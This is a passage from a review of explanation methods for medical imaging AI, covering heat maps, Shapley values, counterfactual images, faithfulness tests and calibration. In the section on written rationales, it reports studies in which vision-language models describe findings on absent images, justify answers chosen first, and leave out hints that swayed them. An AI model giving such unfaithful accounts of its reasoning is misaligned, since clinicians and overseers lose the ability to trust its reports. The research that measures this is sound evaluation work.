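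Occlusion has two further weaknesses. A scan with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this objection to pixel-altering tests in general. Occlusion can also miss evidence that appears twice. Suppose a scan with two bleeds scores 0.96, and the score is 0.94 with either bleed hidden but 0.10 with both hidden. Hiding one at a time lowers the score by only 0.02, which makes both bleeds look unimportant.

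One remedy is to hide several regions at once. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, divides the image into patches of similar pixels, hides many combinations of patches, and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores. The weight of each patch is its estimated contribution. LIME also works without access to the model's internal workings, but *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, warns that LIME's results may depend on the chosen settings.

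### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payment fairly among people who earned it together. In a diagnostic model, they divide the score among the inputs, which can be regions of the scan or facts from the patient's record.

Suppose a tool estimates the probability that a lung nodule is cancer. Feature A is a spiky edge on the nodule and feature B is a history of heavy smoking. The tool predicts 0.2 with neither feature, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. The method divides the difference, 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, between the two features. How much each feature adds depends on which one is added first, so the method averages over both orders.

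| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B first, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The shares of 0.45 and 0.25 add up to 0.7. The same calculation gives each of the two bleeds in the earlier example a share of 0.43, so the method doesn't overlook duplicated evidence as occlusion does. For any number of features, the formula is

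$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out feature $i$, and $f(S)$ is the prediction when the model has only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the group $S$ comes before feature $i$.

The two shares don't show how the features work together. A alone adds 0.3 and B alone adds 0.1, but together they add 0.7, and the method splits the extra 0.3 evenly between them. A clinician who sees only 0.45 and 0.25 can't tell that most of the effect of smoking in this prediction depends on the spiky edge.

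In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) named their version of the method SHAP. They proved that, among explanations that add up one contribution per feature, only Shapley values meet three requirements. The contributions must account for the whole prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters more.

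The proof does not settle what a prediction "without" a feature means. Most networks can't run with an input missing, so the software has to fill the gap, perhaps with values from other patients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that this choice affects the result. For example, a model might ignore smoking altogether but be used on patients among whom smokers nearly always have spiky nodules. Smoking gets no credit if the software fills in the missing edge from patients in general, but nearly half the credit if it fills it in from other smokers, because smokers are likely to have spiky edges. Neither calculation contains an error. The first describes what the model computed, while the second also reflects which features tend to occur together.

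Mathematically well-founded methods can disagree too. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model whose score is the smaller of its two inputs. The inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline for both is zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, because it alone limits the score at every step from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

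Computing exact values quickly becomes impractical because the number of combinations doubles with every feature. Two features need four predictions, but 20 need more than a million. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, runs the model on a sample of the combinations and estimates the shares with a weighted regression. It works on any model that accepts altered inputs. Shapley values still suit a tool that uses a few dozen measurements better than one that reads raw pixels. For example, a list of contributions would suit the cachexia model that Holm and colleagues are developing.

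### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a copy of the patient's scan, edited so that the model returns a different output. If the tool reports retinopathy, the copy might show the same eye without certain lesions, and the difference between the two images serves as the explanation.

The edit has to look realistic, because the smallest change that flips a model's decision is often invisible, which makes it an adversarial input and useless as an explanation. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) avoid this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic images by removing the noise in small steps. They trained it mainly on retinal photographs from a diabetes screening programme.

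The software edits a photograph by adding noise until it is halfway to pure noise, then using the diffusion model to remove the noise step by step. At every step, it uses the classifier's gradients to push the image towards the desired diagnosis and penalises distance from the original to keep the patient's own blood vessels in place. Each counterfactual took an average of 1.14 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor.

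In a test, experts could not tell the edited photographs from real ones, and the edited photographs contained clinically meaningful lesions. The experts could identify edited retinal OCT scans, which are cross-sections made with light, more often than chance. Realistic edits can also mislead, because the diffusion model has learned what diseased eyes look like and may add signs of disease that the classifier does not use. A standard classifier gave poor guidance alone, so Ilanchezian and colleagues combined its gradients with those of a second classifier trained to resist adversarial inputs. The edited image therefore reflects both classifiers. Ilanchezian and colleagues propose using such images to teach clinicians and inform patients, rather than to check a diagnosis.

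*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) describes software that edits small tiles from microscope slides of tumours, with the stated aim of auditing a model. One classifier in the study predicts microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some bowel cancers. Pathologists described what changed in the tissue as the prediction moved from one class to the other. The researchers also separated changes in staining from changes in tissue structure, and found that structure was mainly responsible for the shifts in the prediction. The distinction matters because staining differs between laboratories, and a classifier could easily learn to rely on it as a shortcut.

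The retinal method needs the classifier's gradients, and the pathology method can explain only classifiers built on the features that its own software extracts. A hospital would also need suitable images and powerful computers to train the diffusion model; Žigutytė and colleagues used four to eight high-end graphics processors.

### Similar past cases and prototypes

Software can compare a new scan with earlier cases, as radiologists often do with difficult scans. It matches the network's list of features for the new scan against the stored lists of past patients and returns the closest cases with their confirmed diagnoses. Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic accuracy of content-based dermatoscopic image retrieval with deep classification features*, tested this on magnified photographs of skin lesions. Diagnosing a lesion from the retrieved images was about as accurate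 as using the network's own scores.

The search needs the network's features and an archive of past scans with reliable diagnoses, but it is fast once the archive exists. A match shows that the network represents two scans similarly, but not which property they share, which could be the shape of the lesion or the brand of camera. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* advises checking that the patients in the archive resemble those the hospital treats.

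A prototype model learns a small set of typical image parts during training, then calculates its score for a new scan from how closely the scan's regions match them. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) built such a model in *A case-based interpretable deep learning model for classification of mass lesions in digital mammography*. It classifies the edges of breast masses and then predicts whether a mass is malignant. It classified edge type as accurately as an ordinary network trained on the same data. The explanation shows the part of the mass that matched and the learned example it matched, so a clinician can judge whether the two look alike. However, a developer has to choose this design before training.

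### Models that predict clinical signs first

A saliency map shows which part of a scan influenced the output, but not which feature of that part mattered. For example, a heat map over a nodule doesn't show whether its size or its spiky edge raised the score. A concept bottleneck model addresses this by first using a network to predict a set of named clinical signs from the scan. A second, usually much simpler, model then calculates the diagnosis from those signs alone.

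In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained a network on knee X-rays to predict signs such as bone spurs, then grade the severity of arthritis from those signs. Its accuracy was competitive with an ordinary network's, and correcting wrongly predicted signs improved it.

A clinician can make this kind of correction on a single case. Suppose a lung nodule model has two signs, a spiky edge and recent growth, each scored from 0 to 1, and calculates

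$$z = -2 + 2.5 \times \text{spiky edge} + 1.5 \times \text{growth}$$

With 0.9 for the edge and 0.2 for growth, $z$ is 0.55 and the sigmoid gives a score of 0.63. If the radiologist checks the edge, finds that it is smooth and changes the 0.9 to 0, the score falls to 0.15, which shows that the original score depended on a sign that was absent.

The developer needs training scans labelled with every sign as well as the diagnosis. A neural network still predicts the signs, and it can use a shortcut to recognise a spiky edge as easily as to recognise cancer. Rahman and colleagues caution that explanations from built-in methods still need validation afterwards.

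For a model without such a stage, researchers can use TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). They collect images with and without a sign, find the direction in the network's feature space that separates the two groups, and measure how often moving in that direction raises the score. This requires access to the network's internal activations. The result is usually a percentage over many cases, so TCAV is better for learning whether a model responds to spiky edges in general than for explaining one patient's output.

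### Written rationales

Vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text, can give reasons for their findings. For example, one might report a subdural bleed and cite a bright crescent along the left side of the skull. Asking a model for its reasons takes less effort than any other method, and the answer reads more naturally. Such explanations apparently come from general-purpose or research systems rather than FDA-authorised devices.

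These models write their replies one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on the image and on everything written so far. If the finding comes first, the reasons after it can't have produced it, and the model may be writing what usually follows such a finding in a report. Putting the reasons first allows them to influence the finding, but the model can still reach the finding in a way the text doesn't mention.

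*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, published in August 2026, takes the same position. It concludes that rationales from models such as GPT-4 and Med-Gemini make the models appear transparent without revealing the underlying computation. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 with newer models, but the problem comes from how these systems produce text rather than from one version. The review recommends judging a rationale separately on its usefulness, factual accuracy, basis in the image and faithfulness to the prediction process.

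A clinician can check some of the model's written rationale directly. If it mentions a bright crescent on the left, the radiologist can open the slice and look for it. If the crescent isn't there, that is a good reason to distrust the reply. Finding it supports the diagnosis but doesn't establish that the model used it, so the rationale works best as a list of claims to verify on the scan.

### What a closed product allows

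Many commercial tools return only an output. With a product like the bleed detector that Fang and colleagues tested, a hospital can explain an output only by altering the scan and running the tool again, unless the vendor supplies its own explanation.

Even those methods may not work well if the product returns only a yes/no label, which shows only changes that cross the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and hiding a region lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.55, the label stays the same and the region appears irrelevant. The product may also reject altered scans, or the contract may forbid testing with them. The hospital would have to keep the altered copies out of patients' records.

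The law gives hospitals little power to demand explanations from vendors. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, but that right does not cover medical devices, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but this obligation doesn't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028. For now, the best time to ask for a score and an explanation is before buying the product.

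| The clinician's question | Method | Possible with a closed product? |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly where did the evidence for this finding come from? | Grad-CAM | Only if the vendor supplies the map |
| Which pixels account for the score, compared with a blank image? | Integrated gradients | Only if the vendor supplies the map |
| Would the score fall if this region were hidden? | Occlusion | Yes, if the product accepts altered scans and shows a score; a yes/no label gives much less |
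| How much did each region or measurement contribute? | LIME or Kernel SHAP | As for occlusion, with many more runs |
| What would have to change for a different output? | Counterfactual image | No, it needs gradients or the model's own features |
| Which past patients had scans like this one? | Similar cases | Only if the vendor builds it in; a search with another network doesn't explain this output |
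| Which learned examples does the score rest on? | Prototype model | Only if the vendor designed the product this way |
| Which clinical signs led to the diagnosis? | Concept bottleneck model | Only if the vendor designed the product this way |
| Does the model respond to this sign in general? | TCAV | No, it needs the network's interior |
| Which stated reasons can I verify on the scan? | Written rationale | Only if the product itself writes text; a chatbot's account of another tool's output is a guess |

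## Testing whether an explanation can be believed

A heat map that highlights a tumour can look right to a radiologist even if the tumour did not raise the model's score. Plausibility is how closely an explanation matches what an expert would point to, while faithfulness, which some researchers call fidelity, is how closely it reflects what the model computed. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework by FDA staff, gives the example of a model that tells sick patients from healthy ones by the patient information in the background of the image. A heat map that highlights this information is faithful, but implausible because no radiologist would base a diagnosis on it.

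Suppose a model reports a tumour on a scan that also has a hospital's marker in the corner.

| | Map highlights the tumour | Map highlights the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Model used the tumour | Plausible and faithful | Implausible and unfaithful: a sound output looks wrong |
| Model used the marker | Plausible but unfaithful: the map hides the shortcut | Implausible but faithful: the map exposes the shortcut |

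A clinician who looks at the map can judge only whether the explanation is plausible. Testing whether it is faithful, meaning that the model used the highlighted part of the scan, requires experiments on the model, which researchers often skip. Rahman and colleagues note that brain imaging researchers often choose an explanation method without considering its weaknesses.

### How the tests work

A localisation test compares heat maps with radiologists' outlines of the disease. One measure is overlap, the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the total area they cover together. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 33%. Another is the hit rate, the share of maps whose brightest point falls inside the outline. Both measures need a comparison with chance, since a large outline is easy to hit. Localisation measures plausibility, so a model that relies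 on a marker in the image instead of the disease can fail the test because its maps faithfully highlight the marker.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced a test of faithfulness in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The tester makes a heat map, replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, and makes the map again. A network with random weights has learned nothing about disease, so the new map should look very different. If it looks much the same, the method is probably tracing edges in the image rather than showing what the network has learned. Passing the test is only weak evidence of faithfulness, because it shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way.

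To test repeatability, developers train the same network design twice from different random starting weights and compare the two maps of each scan. They can also compare maps from two different designs. A failure here is harder to interpret, because two networks may reach the same diagnosis from different features, in which case faithful maps would differ. Lago and colleagues describe a related test, called consistency, which keeps the network the same and alters the scan slightly. In synthetic mammograms, lowering the radiation dose or rotating the image changed the heat maps notably, although the model's accuracy stayed stable.

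The deletion test is the most direct test of faithfulness. *Soft-CAM* (2025) describes a typical procedure. The software divides the scan into patches of 33 × 33 pixels, hides them one by one, starting with the brightest on the heat map, and records the model's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. The area under the confidence curve summarises the result, with a smaller area indicating a more faithful map.

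Suppose a scan scores 0.90, and the score falls to 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 after the software hides the 10%, 20% and 30% of patches that the map ranks highest. The average of the four scores is 0.40. If hiding the same number of patches in random order gives 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70, the average, again including the original 0.90, is 0.81. The map is therefore much better than chance at identifying regions that matter to the score.

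The result depends heavily on what replaces the hidden patches. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested heat maps from a breast MRI classifier in four ways in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. When they filled the patches with a value darker than anything in the scans, the area under Grad-CAM's curve was 0.347, barely better than the 0.355 for random order. The filled scans were so unlike the training data that the model's confidence fell sharply whichever patches were hidden.

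Their model was a transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses attention weights to set how much each patch draws on the others. The researchers could therefore leave patches out of the calculation instead of painting over them. When they did, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and random order 0.512. Changing how patches were removed made the same maps look clearly informative instead of nearly worthless, so a vendor's deletion result means little without the replacement method and the score for random order. The study used only 116 test scans and a three-class classifier that was right 57% of the time, so its ranking of the methods may not hold for better models.

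Poolpol and colleagues also found that most methods highlighted the lesion in cancer cases but had quite different deletion scores. On scans without a lesion, two methods with similar scores produced visibly different maps. A radiologist who chose among these methods by eye could easily have picked a less faithful one.

### The first large tests on medical images

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) applies the localisation, randomisation and repeatability tests to eight saliency methods, using 10,675 chest X-rays from a pneumothorax dataset and 14,863 from a pneumonia dataset.

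The localisation test compared the heat maps with a baseline mask, made by averaging the radiologists' outlines from the training and validation images. The same mask was used for every patient, so it contained no information about the individual. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are highest when a map ranks every diseased pixel above every healthy one. On pneumothorax, the mask scored 0.142 and the eight heat-map methods ranged from 0.024 to 0.224. On pneumonia, the mask scored 0.465 and the methods ranged from 0.160 to 0.519. Only XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients by adding whole regions at a time, did significantly better than the mask on both datasets.

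The table gives the results for three of the methods. The first answer in each cell is for pneumothorax and the second for pneumonia.

| Test | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it locate disease better than the average mask? | No / No | No / No | Yes / Yes |
| Does the map change enough when the weights are random? | Yes / Yes | No / No | No / No |
| Do maps agree between two trainings of one design? | No / Yes | No / No | Yes / Yes |
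| Do maps agree between two designs? | No / Yes | No / No | No / Yes |

All eight methods failed at least one test. XRAI had the best localisation scores but failed the randomisation test on both datasets, so localisation can't replace the other tests. A map can fall on the disease because of the structure of the image, whatever the model has learned. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test but localised disease less well than XRAI. In a shorter study of the pneumonia images, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) also retrained a network on randomly flipped labels, and Grad-CAM again responded most.

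Networks trained to outline or box the disease located it significantly better than every heat map, with scores of 0.404 and 0.596. Arun and colleagues therefore recommend using such networks to locate abnormalities.

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared seven methods with a separate group of radiologists on ten chest X-ray findings, scoring both against the same reference outlines. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but on average its overlap with the reference was 24.0% worse than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% worse. The gap was largest for small findings and those with complex shapes. Grad-CAM's overlap was better than the radiologists' for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung filled with fluid). These areas often have blurred edges, which may explain why the radiologists'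 outlines agreed less with the reference.

Accurate classification did not ensure accurate maps. The model detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the device in only 35.5% of cases. Saporta and colleagues caution that either the model or the method may be at fault. The model may have recognised these patients by something other than the device, or it may have used the device but Grad-CAM's coarse grid failed to mark a thin tube. Localisation alone can't distinguish between the two.

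### Retests since 2025

One way to tell whether a poor explanation map is due to the explanation method or the model is to select cases in which the model demonstrably used the marked region. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts with X-rays on which experts had drawn a box around a finding. The researchers kept only those that a vision-language model read correctly. They then used image-editing software to remove the finding from the box, and kept the case if the model's answer flipped. Finally, they edited the rest of the image and kept the case only if the answer stayed the same. This left 3,940 cases across six models. In these cases, a poor map is mainly due to the explanation method.

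None of the 11 existing methods identified the region reliably. When the models answered directly, the average overlap with the box on the three datasets was 34%, 9% and 20% for Grad-CAM and 12%, 9% and 13% for integrated gradients. One method reached 39% on the first dataset, but its maps covered nearly all of the box and much of the surrounding image, so they would hardly help a reader find anything. This measure may be somewhat too harsh, because a map that marks only the decisive part of a large box also gets a low score. Xiong and colleagues' own method, which hides whole anatomical regions and measures the effect, scored 54%, 15% and 33%. Part of its lead may come from its list of regions, which the researchers took from the first dataset.

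Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, compared heat maps with occlusion, in which they hid each patch of an X-ray in turn and recorded how much the model's answer shifted. In three versions of the medical model MedGemma and in the general model Qwen3-VL, the attention maps correlated slightly negatively with these shifts, between −0.05 and −0.17. On a second dataset, MedGemma's correlation was slightly positive, at about 0.06. In both cases, the bright regions gave almost no indication of which regions affected the answer. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of +0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had little influence for a heat map to explain.

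Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested two ordinary X-ray classifiers, whose Grad-CAM maps located disease better than shuffled maps on every measure. This suggests that the failure is not universal, but the contrast is limited because one classifier's hit rate was 37.5%, lower than that of the best vision-language maps.

The evidence for heat maps from ordinary classifiers is better, but still mixed. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, trained three kinds of convolutional network to tell malignant from benign lesions on mammograms and tested them on 1,345 views with cancer. In 94% to 99% of views, removing the pixels that the map ranked highest lowered the model's score more than removing those it ranked lowest. The maps therefore contained information about the model, although doing better than the reverse ranking is an easy test to pass.

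The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell within 5 mm of the cancer in 58% of non-dense breasts but only 44% of dense ones, where white tissue can hide a tumour. Much of this gap arose because cancers in dense breasts more often appeared as calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks), which the maps located less well than solid lumps. After adjustment for such differences, Grad-CAM still missed about 8 more cancers per 100 in dense breasts, but this gap was not statistically significant once Jaheen corrected for the number of tests. The models also relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, so some maps that missed the cancer may have correctly shown what the model was using. The images were digitised films, so results on modern digital mammograms could differ.

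### Whether heat maps expose unknown shortcuts

Developers often use heat maps to look for shortcuts. According to *RoentMod* (2025), experts have found visible shortcuts in medical models this way, but only after reviewing large sets of maps by hand. A clinician checking a single output has only one map to review.

A map is most likely to expose a shortcut that occupies a small, visible area. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes one component of a chest X-ray model that, in 123 of 200 images, concentrated on the corners, where staff had added text. In one case, it gave a single patch of text 68 times the attention that an even spread would have given it. Anyone who saw this map would be suspicious, but attention shows only where one part of the network draws information from, so the tester would still have to cover the text and see whether the output changes.

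Other shortcuts have no visible location. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites the same group's earlier work on brain MRI, in which classifiers for Alzheimer's disease used traces of the patient's sex and race that people can't see in the scan. The group found this by comparing the classifier's disease maps with maps for sex and race. A radiologist who saw only the disease map would have had no reason to suspect it. The pneumonia study in New York raises a similar problem, because most squares of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify the hospital. A model could identify the hospital from the lungs themselves, and a faithful heat map would then highlight the lungs and look normal.

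In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on artefacts they had planted in the images, then measured whether explanations revealed this to someone who didn't know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for artefacts with no clear outline, such as a blurred background. Heat maps also sometimes highlighted an artefact that the model did not use. A normal-looking heat map is therefore weak evidence that a model does not rely on an artefact, and a suspicious one needs a follow-up test.

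### Written rationales

A written rationale is faithful only if the text reflects the image and the answer follows from the text. Researchers can test these two conditions separately, and a model may pass one test and fail the other.

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested whether two medical models' answers about radiology images follow from their written reasoning. They changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as the side of the body or the severity, inserted the altered text as if the model had just written it, and let the model complete the answer. The answer changed to match the edit in 73.5% of eligible questions for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma, so both models used their stated reasoning in most cases. Changes between left and right had the least effect, which is worrying because the side of a finding can determine where a surgeon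 operates.

The measured faithfulness depended on how the researchers presented the edit. When they labelled the same text as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med's answer followed it in only 33.3% of cases. Bhowal and colleagues consider the test that gave the higher figure better, because in that test the model can't treat the text as someone else's claim.

Results have been worse on the other test, whether the text reflects the image. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025), models received a blank placeholder instead of an image for a question about a heart attack, and several confidently described findings on a heart tracing that wasn't there. When the researchers changed the image but kept the question, models sometimes gave the same answer and supported it with contradictory visual descriptions. They seemed to pick an answer first and then justify it.

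Rationales can also leave out what influenced the answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested three closed-source language models on medical reasoning. Removing a reasoning step improved accuracy more often than it harmed it, and few steps were individually necessary. When the researchers added hints to the questions, the rationales from two of the three models almost never mentioned the hints' influence. The step-removal test is limited because masking the text may have affected the models in other ways.

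A hospital can run one useful test without access to a model's internal workings. *CheXthought* (2026) describes blacking out the region of an X-ray that shows the disease and counting how often the model still reports the finding. If the model describes a pneumothorax in the blacked-out region, its description can't come from that region. A few dozen old cases with clear findings would be enough to reveal a severe problem, if the product accepts altered images.

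### The dispute over whether explanations are needed

These failures have led some researchers to argue that clinicians shouldn't rely on explanations for individual patients. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that rigorous validation is a better safeguard, as do Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) see a role for explanations but conclude that the need for one depends on the tool, its users and its setting.

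The argument for validation is that patients need correct outputs, and trials and test sets measure correctness directly. Doctors likewise prescribe some drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that the drugs work. A diagnostic model can still pass an ordinary validation study by using a shortcut and then fail at another hospital. But the hip fracture and pneumonia studies found such shortcuts mainly through better validation, such as matching patients by scanner or testing at an outside hospital. This supports stricter validation more than it supports heat maps.

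A stronger argument for explanations is that validation measures average performance, while a clinician has to judge the output for one patient. An explanation would help with that only if it looked different when the output was wrong. Localisation and deletion tests do not measure this, and a faithful map can highlight a reasonable region even when the model is wrong.

Babic and colleagues also argue that explanations made after the fact give clinicians a false sense of understanding, because they come from a second, simpler model that approximates the first. This describes LIME well, since LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the model's scores. It is less accurate for Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, which use the model's own gradients. But explanations that use those gradients can still be unfaithful to the model. Integrated gradients failed the randomisation test on both of Arun and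 colleagues' datasets.

Cynthia Rudin drew a different conclusion from the same weakness in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). She argues that developers should build models people can understand from the start, and that this need not reduce accuracy, especially when the inputs are meaningful measurements. Her case is weaker for scans, which consist of raw pixels, than for blood tests. Still, the prototype model for breast masses and the knee X-ray model that predicts clinical signs first were both competitive with ordinary networks, though such models also need validation.

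Ghassemi and colleagues also argue that even a perfectly faithful heat map can mislead, because it doesn't show which feature of a region mattered. People tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have used themselves. Models that name the signs they use avoid this ambiguity, and counterfactual images partly avoid it.

Amann and colleagues start from how people use a tool. Their example is software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. The software had recognised more arrests than dispatchers did, but in a randomised trial its alerts did not significantly improve the dispatchers' recognition. Accuracy is of little use if the dispatcher ignores the alert, and an explanation might help the dispatcher decide when to act on it. Opponents can answer that an explanation might also make people follow wrong alerts. Only experiments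 on clinicians can settle this disagreement, because tests of the model can't show how people will respond.

On present evidence, the case for validation is stronger than the case for explanations, because every tool needs validation and no explanation method has yet been reliable enough to replace it. The case for explanations is strongest where clinicians can't check the output by looking, as when a tool predicts cachexia from patterns across the whole body. But explanations of these outputs are also the hardest to test, because no radiologist can outline the correct region. Developers therefore can't use localisation tests and have to rely on randomisation tests, deletion tests and studies of clinicians' decisions.

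### Using a heat map for one patient

Before relying on a heat map, a department should ask the vendor for randomisation and deletion results on the model it is buying, since results for Grad-CAM on one network may not apply to another. Lago and colleagues propose a scorecard for reporting such results but set no pass marks, so the department must decide which results are good enough. They also recommend testing plausibility before fidelity, but a department that rejected every implausible map then could discard faithful maps that expose a flawed model.

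If the map highlights something that isn't the disease, the clinician has a good reason to doubt the output. Suppose a tool reports a pneumothorax and its map highlights a chest tube, which is a treatment for that condition. The tool may have detected the treatment rather than the disease, and could miss a pneumothorax in an untreated patient. Where the product allows it, covering the tube in the image and running the tool again is a better test than the map. If the score falls sharply, the output adds little to what the tube already shows.

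If the map highlights a possible lesion, the radiologist should look there. Any sign of disease the radiologist sees there is evidence for the diagnosis, but the position of the bright area shouldn't raise the probability any further. If the radiologist sees nothing, the map is not a reason to override that reading.

A map that misses a lesion is a poor reason to reject a positive output. In Jaheen's mammograms, Grad-CAM's brightest point missed 42% of cancers in non-dense breasts and 56% in dense breasts. A map also cannot confirm a negative output, because an uncoloured region may still contain a bleed that the model failed to detect.

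## Measuring how confident to be in one output

Even a faithful heat map doesn't show a clinician how likely the output is to be wrong. The tool's own score is a rough guide. A bleed detector that scores one scan 0.97 and another 0.55 is usually more reliable on the first, but the scores can be far from the true probabilities of a bleed. Developers can correct the scores or measure confidence in other ways, and a hospital can do some of this itself.

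### Why a score is not a probability

Training pushes scores towards the extremes. With the usual loss function, a training scan that shows a bleed adds 0.105 to the loss if it scores 0.90 and 0.010 if it scores 0.99. Gradient descent therefore keeps raising the score even after the network classifies the scan correctly. On new scans the network makes more mistakes, but its scores remain just as extreme. Sarah Verboom, a breast imaging researcher at Radboud University Medical Center, says in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) that "deep neural networks tend to be overconfident in their predictions."

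The mix of patients in training also affects what a score means. Cancer is rare in screening, so developers often train on batches with equal numbers of images with and without cancer. Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, balanced the batches for their mammography model, so they don't treat its scores as probabilities of cancer. Suppose a score of 0.8, or odds of 4:1, is correct when half the patients have the disease. Where only 5% have it, the starting odds are 1:19 instead of 1:1, so the same score means odds of 4:19, or a probability of 17%.

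### Measuring and repairing calibration

To measure calibration, a department collects past scans with confirmed diagnoses, groups them by the tool's score, and compares each group's average score with the share of patients in that group who had the disease. Here is an invented example with 1,000 head CTs.

| Range of scores | Scans | Average score | Scans with a bleed | Observed frequency | Gap |
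|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 700 | 0.05 | 56 | 8% | 3 points |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.50 | 35 | 35% | 15 points |
| 0.8 to 1 | 200 | 0.95 | 150 | 75% | 20 points |

A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and weights each by its share of the scans:

$$0.7\times 3 + 0.1\times 15 + 0.2\times 20 = 7.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

This average hides the largest problem because most scans have low scores and a small gap. A clinician who reads 0.95 as "95% certain" is wrong by 20 percentage points, and high-scoring outputs are the ones that call for action. The underlying chart, which plots observed frequency against score, is more useful.

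Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. It divides the network's final sum $z$ by one number, the temperature, before the sigmoid function. A temperature of 2 moves a score of 0.95 to 0.81 and a score of 0.05 to 0.19. In this example that isn't good enough, because the tool also overestimates the risk in general, and the low scores end up too high. A slightly more flexible method, Platt scaling, fits a slope and an offset:

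$$\text{probability} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

With $a = 0.6$ and $b = -0.67$, scores of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95 become 0.08, 0.34 and 0.75, almost exactly the observed frequencies. A hospital can do this for a closed product that displays its score, because it can calculate $z$ as $\ln\big(\text{score}/(1-\text{score})\big)$, but not for one that displays only a yes/no label.

Neither method changes how the tool ranks the scans, so AUROC stays the same and the tool becomes no better at separating bleeds from healthy scans. Calibration is also a property of a group. A tool that gave every patient in the example a score of 0.24 would be almost perfectly calibrated, since 24% of them have a bleed, but useless. A tool can also be well calibrated overall while overestimating the risk after brain surgery and underestimating it in everyone else.

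### Running a model many times, or training several

Developers can also estimate confidence by changing the model slightly and measuring how much the output changes. Many networks use dropout during training, which sets a random selection of the internal values to zero at each step so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. Developers normally switch dropout off when the tool goes into use. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same scan through the network perhaps 30 times. Each run uses a slightly different network, and a wider spread of scores indicates more uncertainty.

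A deep ensemble measures confidence in an output using separately trained networks. According to Stanford HAI, the networks have the same design but start training from different random numbers, so each learns slightly differently. An ensemble of five needs five times as much training as a single network, and five runs per scan.

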